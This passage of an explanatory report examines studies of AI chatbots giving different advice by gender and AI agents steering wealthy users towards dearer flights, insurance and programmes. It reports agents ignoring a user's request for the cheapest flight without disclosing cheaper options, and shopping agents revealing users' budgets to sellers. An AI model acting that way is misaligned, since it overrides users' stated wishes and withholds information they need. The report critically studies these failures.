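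In another set of 23,310 profiles, each naming one of 777 districts, men's average advantage was only 2.5% before the advice and 7.9% after it. Mahajan concludes that GPT-4o relies more on gender when it has no information about location, but age may explain much of the difference. The first set covered ages 18 to 70, and its gender gap was especially large at 70. The profiles in the second set must all have had the same age, because two genders, 777 districts, five education levels and three employment statuses account for all 23,310 of them. A fair test would compare profiles with and without a district while keeping age the same.

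A second model compared the answers given to men and women. By the model's assessment, women more often got advice about cautious saving, self-help groups and working from home, while men more often got advice about investment and starting a business. A human check of 200 cases supported 97% of its assessments, although a simple keyword count found little difference in topics. Mahajan also found limited overlap in wording between matched answers, with an average similarity of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. But each profile received only one answer, so the study can't show how much two answers to the same profile would have differed by chance.

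Some evidence suggests a gap in other models too. SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026) reports a study by Foltyn and Olsson in which the gender gap in the share of savings that 33 models recommended putting into equities averaged 1.8 percentage points. That is much smaller than the 60.1% gap in Mahajan's starting estimates, but the two studies measured different things.

### Two users ask for the same career advice

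Suppose Emma and James are marketing managers of the same age, with the same experience and the same job offer. Each asks a chatbot what to negotiate, and the chatbot has no information about them except their names. It tells Emma to ask for $118,000, remote work and parental leave, and James to ask for $121,000, shares and help with relocation.

The salary difference is the easier part to judge. Emma presumably wants to be paid as much as James, so she would be better off with his figure. The advice therefore violates envy-freeness, to use the term from the clinical test. Even if some employers resist women's requests more, which would make a lower figure realistic, the chatbot could give Emma the same figure as James, explain the risk and let her decide.

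The other terms are harder to judge because either list could suit either person. Suppose 60% of women and 30% of men care most about flexibility, and everyone else cares most about shares. If the chatbot put shares first for everyone, it would match the priorities of 40% of women and 70% of men. Putting flexibility first for women only would raise the women's figure to 60% and leave the men's unchanged. This second approach is more accurate, and neither sex would do better on average with the other's advice. Yet 40% of women would get the wrong priorities because of their sex, and they would have no way of knowing.

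Born and colleagues call this statistical discrimination, even if the averages are correct, because it applies a group's preferences to someone who has not stated her own. They add that preferences depend on circumstances, citing a 2026 working paper by Jalal which suggests that the gap between women's and men's preferences for family-friendly terms narrows when people see the long-term cost in pay. Emma might choose differently if she learned that cost, but a chatbot that assumed her preference would be less likely to mention it.

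The chatbot could avoid guessing by asking both users whether they care more about pay or flexibility. It could also use facts they had already provided. If Emma had mentioned that she was expecting a baby, putting parental leave first would be useful. An audit could check whether the chatbot does the same for James when he mentions that he is expecting a baby. If it did not mention leave to him, it would be relying on a stereotype about who looks after children.

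Users' reactions can help to decide which kinds of personalisation are acceptable, provided they know what the chatbot is doing. In a survey of 2,131 adults reported by HR Dive, a third had asked AI about their pay or how to negotiate it. When told that AI can recommend lower salaries for women and people of colour, half said they were disappointed and a third were angry, but 16% didn't mind. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that companies deploying chatbots should disclose information about their users and how they personalise answers. A chatbot could also give its reason within the answer. Emma might welcome being told that leave came first because she mentioned a baby, but probably not that it came first because of her name.

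Some cases remain unclear even with disclosure. Eloundou and colleagues found that ChatGPT might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name, and that it used female pronouns for a story's main character slightly more often when the user had a female name. Some users would enjoy a heroine who resembles them, but the assumption would irritate others. A setting that users can change would suit both groups better than a fixed rule.

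### Why identical answers are not the solution

Giving everyone the same answer would remove every difference that a matched-request audit can measure, but it would also remove adaptations that people want. A wheelchair user planning a trip needs hotels with step-free access, and someone learning English may have asked for simple words. A user's sex can also matter, for instance in advice about symptoms or maternity rights. Eloundou and colleagues point out that a chatbot that never responds has no name bias, and say the aim is not to make chatbots ignore memory and custom instructions.

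After ordinary preference training, a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer is also likely to give the one that suits the majority. In the example above, putting shares first for everyone served men better than women, even though the chatbot ignored sex. An audit that only compared the answers given to Emma and James would miss this gap, but measuring how well the answers matched each user's own priorities would reveal it.

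Born and colleagues suggest that personalisation could also narrow gaps if a chatbot countered stereotypes, for example by making sure women hear about shares and promotion. But a chatbot that did this only for women would still treat them according to their sex. Telling both Emma and James about pay, promotion and leave, and letting them choose, would counter the stereotype without assuming what either wants.

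### Names and invented users as substitutes for real people

A name is an imperfect signal of sex or race, and it can also suggest a person's age or social class. Born and colleagues used several names for each sex to reduce this problem, but all the names were stereotypically White. The OpenAI study covered only English text, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, and its names came largely from US sources. OpenAI's summary, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, acknowledges that not everyone discloses their name and that other information probably affects the answers too.

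Matched requests also remove some of the differences between real users. If women and men describe the same problem in different words, a chatbot may treat them differently because of the wording, but an audit that sends identical words can't detect this. Eloundou and colleagues replayed only the first message of each chat, because a different first answer could change what the user wrote next. Any bias that builds up over a long conversation would therefore be missing from their results.

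Names may understate the bias that users with detailed profiles face, but invented biographies may overstate it. Few people begin a science question by describing their education and village, and a model may react strongly to such a description because it looks important. Poole-Dayan and colleagues wrote most of their biographies with a language model, and they acknowledge that such text tends towards caricature and may have exaggerated their results.

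Requests from real people avoid some of these problems. MIT Sloan describes a 2026 study by Choukhmane and colleagues, who asked 1,000 people to describe their finances and write questions about saving and investing. The researchers sent these to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, then simulated how people would fare if they followed the advice from age 22 to 90. Such prompts preserve differences in how people write, but they also contain real differences in income and goals, so unequal advice is not necessarily biased.

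Researchers could combine the two methods by collecting real requests and what each person wanted from the answer. They could then change only the stored name or profile and check whether the new answer served that person better or worse. OpenAI used real requests in its audit but did not ask the users what they wanted.

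## AI agents that recommend dearer options to richer users

An AI agent is a language model that can use other software, for instance to search for flights, read email or book a ticket. It can learn more about a user than a chatbot can, for example by reading a tax return in her inbox. The agent needs some of this information to choose well for her, but it can also use it to estimate how much she could afford, even if she only asked for a flight to Chicago.

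Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents recommend more expensive options to richer users in *Et Tu, Brute?*. They ran about 325,000 trials on 13 models. In each trial, an agent searched a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or computer science doctoral programmes and recommended five. Every option had the same price for every user, so an agent could treat users differently only by recommending different options.

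### Measuring the gap

The researchers invented 32 users and called them all Alex so that names could not affect the results. Each user had one of two values for each of five traits: finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The 32 users covered every combination, so the 16 wealthy users had the same mix of the other four traits as the 16 poor ones. Depending on the trial, the agent could look up these traits in a profile, read emails that implied them, or see nothing about the user. One email about taxes, for example, mentioned capital gains of $847,000 for wealthy users and wages of $31,400 for poor ones.

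The measure is

gap = mean recommended price for wealthy users − mean recommended price for poor users

when both groups make the same request. These are the gaps for seven of the models when the agent could look up the full profile:

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | – |
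| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every type of purchase with usable results. The researchers excluded 5 of the 39 combinations of model and type of purchase, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash on doctoral programmes, because the model had often invented options or prices.

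The agents had no instruction to consider wealth and could ignore the user's profile. Most looked up the user's finances in over 90% of trials. GPT-5-nano did so in 87%, but the flights it recommended to richer and poorer users differed in price by only $13, so an agent can read financial data without using it to choose what to recommend. The study does not explain why some models recommend more expensive options to richer users and others don't.

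The gaps would probably be smaller among real users, most of whom are neither very rich nor struggling. The study had no real users, treated wealth as a yes-or-no trait, and tested only single requests with neutral background instructions. A longer conversation could narrow the gaps if users corrected the agent, or widen them if the agent learned more about the users. OpenAI says the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026).

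### Most of the movement was upwards

A gap can arise because an agent steers wealthy users towards dearer options, poor users towards cheaper ones, or both. To separate these effects, Priyanshu and colleagues compared each group's recommendations with those from agents that had no information about the user. On average, personal data raised the price of recommended flights by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poor ones. For insurance, it raised the monthly price by $172 for wealthy users and lowered it by $14 for poor ones, though the $14 drop could be due to chance. Wealthy users therefore accounted for about 62% of the combined price change in flights and 93% in insurance. For doctoral programmes, personal data shifted recommendations towards cheaper options for both groups, but more so for poor users.

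The imbalance was greatest when users expressed no preference about price. Giving the agent personal data then moved its recommendations up the price list by 36 percentile points for wealthy users and down by 2 for poor users. A wealthy user who wanted a low price would have done better by withholding her data, so for her the agent fails the rationality condition used to test clinical scores.

### Guessing a preference or overriding one

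If users have not stated a preference, a gap in recommendations may help or harm them. Wealthy users got better cabins, more direct flights and higher-ranked universities, and some of them would have chosen these anyway. Poor users more often got fully funded doctoral programmes, which many would welcome, though some might also have wanted to hear about a better university. The researchers accept that the gap alone doesn't show whether users gained or lost.

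Wealth can be a poor guide to which insurance plan someone needs. Wealthy users tended to get plans with lower deductibles, the amount a patient pays before the insurer contributes. Suppose one plan costs $200 a month with a deductible of $7,000, and another costs $400 a month with a deductible of $1,000. The first costs $2,400 a year less for someone who needs no treatment, but $3,600 more for someone with large medical bills. A wealthy user can pay a $7,000 bill from her savings, so she needs the second plan less than a poor user for whom that bill would be a disaster. The poor user may not be able to afford $400 a month, but she can't decide that for herself if the agent shows her only cheap plans.

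A request for the cheapest flight is much less ambiguous. Given this request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The cheapest flight available cost $91. The agent had to name five flights, which partly explains the higher averages, but this requirement applied equally to both groups. A wealthy user who wanted the cheapest flight would have been better off with the recommendations given to a poor user, so the agent also fails envy-freeness.

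The average price alone does not show whether a model put the $91 flight first and then added four expensive alternatives. The researchers report that the models mostly offered the more expensive flight without saying that a cheaper one existed or that they had weighed price against anything else. They suggest that a model may interpret "cheapest" as the cheapest option that suits someone of the user's means.

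The other two models in this comparison largely did as the user asked, with gaps of $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. The paper's conclusion that agents override users' preferences "in most cases" is therefore too strong, at least for flights. Claude's overall gap of $198 is an average over four requests: a flight with no stated preference, the cheapest, the most comfortable, and one under $200. If the gap was $20 for the cheapest flight and close to zero under the price limit, it must have averaged about $385 for the other two requests, which left Claude more room to steer.

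The numerical limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is partly arithmetic, since flights started at $91 and an agent that obeys a $200 limit can't produce a gap of more than $109. A limit is also easier for both the agent and the user to check than a word such as "cheapest". But the user must already know what a reasonable price is. A limit set too high still lets the agent steer her towards dearer flights, and one set too low may rule out a flight she would gladly have paid for.

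### What happened when the researchers hid data

Users can't always be so precise, and many privacy settings work by hiding data instead. The researchers blocked one trait at a time from the profile. In other trials they replaced the profile with an inbox of ten emails, two for each trait, and limited how many the agent could open. The table shows the flight gap in dollars:

| Information available | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
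|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 107 | 92 | 198 | 177 |
| Profile without finances | −11 | −1 | 4 | 17 |
| Profile without job | 117 | 123 | 224 | 197 |
| Profile without health | 92 | 88 | 176 | 155 |
| Profile without neighbourhood | 119 | 99 | 214 | 178 |
| Email subject lines only | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Any two emails | 68 | 149 | 248 | 175 |
| All ten emails | 23 | 41 | 59 | 91 |

Hiding the user's finances almost closed the gap. Hiding their job widened it for 12 of the 13 models, while hiding their health narrowed it slightly for most. The largest increase highlighted in the paper was in insurance, where hiding the job raised GPT-5.5's gap by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month. One passage gives the higher figure as $151 and attributes the rise to hiding the neighbourhood, but the full results show $171 for hiding the job and $131 for hiding the neighbourhood.

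Hiding users' jobs from the agent can widen the price gap between the options it recommends to richer and poorer users, because a job can conflict with other evidence of wealth. A wealthy user with an hourly job looks less wealthy than her finances alone suggest, and a poor user with a senior job looks less poor. Without the job, the agent relies more on the user's finances.

The study's design guarantees that hiding finances will work, so this success is less encouraging than it looks. Suppose an agent adds $50 to the price of its recommendations for anyone with a senior job. Half the wealthy users and half the poor ones have senior jobs, so this adds $25 to both averages and leaves no gap. But if 80% of wealthy people and 20% of poor people had senior jobs, the same agent would produce a gap of 0.6 × $50 = $30 without seeing anyone's finances. In real data, jobs and neighbourhoods are proxies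 for wealth, so hiding bank statements would probably leave part of the gap. A test with realistic combinations of traits would show how much of it remains.

Hiding users' finances from an agent can also disadvantage those with low incomes, because the agent can't point out that they may qualify for subsidised insurance or a fee waiver.

Limiting the number of emails worked even less well. Claude's flight gap was $59 with the whole inbox but $248 with two emails, more than with the full profile. The agent chose which emails to open, and Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial ones first in 97% of two-email trials. It then knew little else about the user when it recommended a flight, whereas reading more emails diluted the financial evidence. Claude's insurance gap, however, peaked at four emails. Limiting how much an agent reads does little to protect the user if the agent can still pick the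 most revealing messages.

Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that developers need to control what an agent infers and how it uses those inferences, as well as what it can read. They did not test the simplest control, which is to tell the agent to ignore wealth unless the user mentions a budget. Vijjini and colleagues found that similar instructions about identity reduced bias in the chatbots they studied, but often made them less accurate.

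### Revealing a budget to the seller

An agent that follows its user's wishes perfectly can still cost her money if it reveals to a seller how much she would pay. Alavi and Nozari (2026) studied this in *When Agents Shop for You*, using 720 simulated conversations between an agent shopping for headphones and an agent selling them. A third agent then read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

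In half the conversations, the buyer's agent had a description of its user but no budget. One user was a graduate student for whom "every dollar matters", and another was an audiophile who had spent thousands on equipment. In advance, the researchers had assigned each description a target, the amount they thought such a person would pay. In the other half, the agent had only a budget in dollars and an order to keep it secret. These are the average estimates:

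| Target or secret budget | $50 | $100 | $150 | $200 | $300 | $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate when the agent had a description | $88 | $104 | $163 | $260 | $377 | $510 |
| Estimate when the agent had a secret budget | $111 | $155 | $185 | $185 | $211 | $222 |

With descriptions, each extra dollar in the target raised the estimate by an average of $1.00, compared with $0.21 with secret budgets. Deleting every mention of the user's job, possessions and way of life from the finished conversations lowered the $1.00 figure only to $0.93. The remaining clues were in how the agent shopped. The student's agent debated whether a better pair was worth another $40, while the audiophile's agent asked about technical details and did not object to a price of $399.99.

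Alavi and Nozari call this role coherence, meaning that an agent that represents someone faithfully behaves as that person would, and so reveals what that person would pay. They argue that no privacy instruction can prevent this. Their experiment doesn't establish that claim, because they never told an agent with a description of its user to conceal how price-sensitive the user was. Instead, they edited the conversations afterwards.

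The estimates also look more accurate than a real seller's would be. The result shows that a model's estimates matched the researchers' own judgements of what six types of shopper, such as a student or an audiophile, would spend, but real students vary in how much they spend. The edited conversations still included any decision to buy, which is strong evidence of what someone will pay but comes too late to raise the price of that purchase. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played all three roles, and the selling agent never used the estimates to change a price.

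The researchers propose three defences. An intermediary could turn the user's description into a generic query before the seller sees it, the agent could present a different persona in each session, or a service could pool many buyers so that no seller can link a conversation to a person. All three make the shopping less personal. For example, a student whose query became "wireless headphones" might have to sort through models she could not afford. Giving the agent little more than a number revealed less in this experiment, and a numerical limit reduced steering in the other, but most users would want to describe their needs as well.

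### US rules on prices set from personal data

Sellers can also estimate what a customer will pay from browsing history, location or past purchases. US lawmakers have begun to ban surveillance pricing, the use of such data to charge people different prices for the same product. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that by mid-November 2026, New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland had bans and Seattle had passed one, while the governor had not yet signed a New York State bill. New York City's council approved its own ban on 12 November. It covers prices online and in shops but allows genuine discounts, such as loyalty schemes and lower prices for students. Fines can reach $1,000 per transaction, according to *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026).

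There is no comparable federal ban. But in October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered nine companies, including Delta, Uber and Walmart, to explain how they use personal data in setting prices. Durbin (2026), in *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data*, reports that Delta and Walmart deny using personal data to set individual prices.

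These bans address sellers who charge two people different prices for the same product. In the experiment by Priyanshu and colleagues, an agent with no personal data recommended a $91 economy seat, and one that had read the user's financial emails recommended a $601 business seat. Each seat had the same price for every buyer, so no seller had broken such a ban. A seller who raised a price after estimating a buyer's budget from a conversation would come closer to what the bans describe. Alavi and Nozari warn that rules about particular types of disclosed data would not cover this, because the clues are in the agent's behaviour rather than in a record the buyer handed over.
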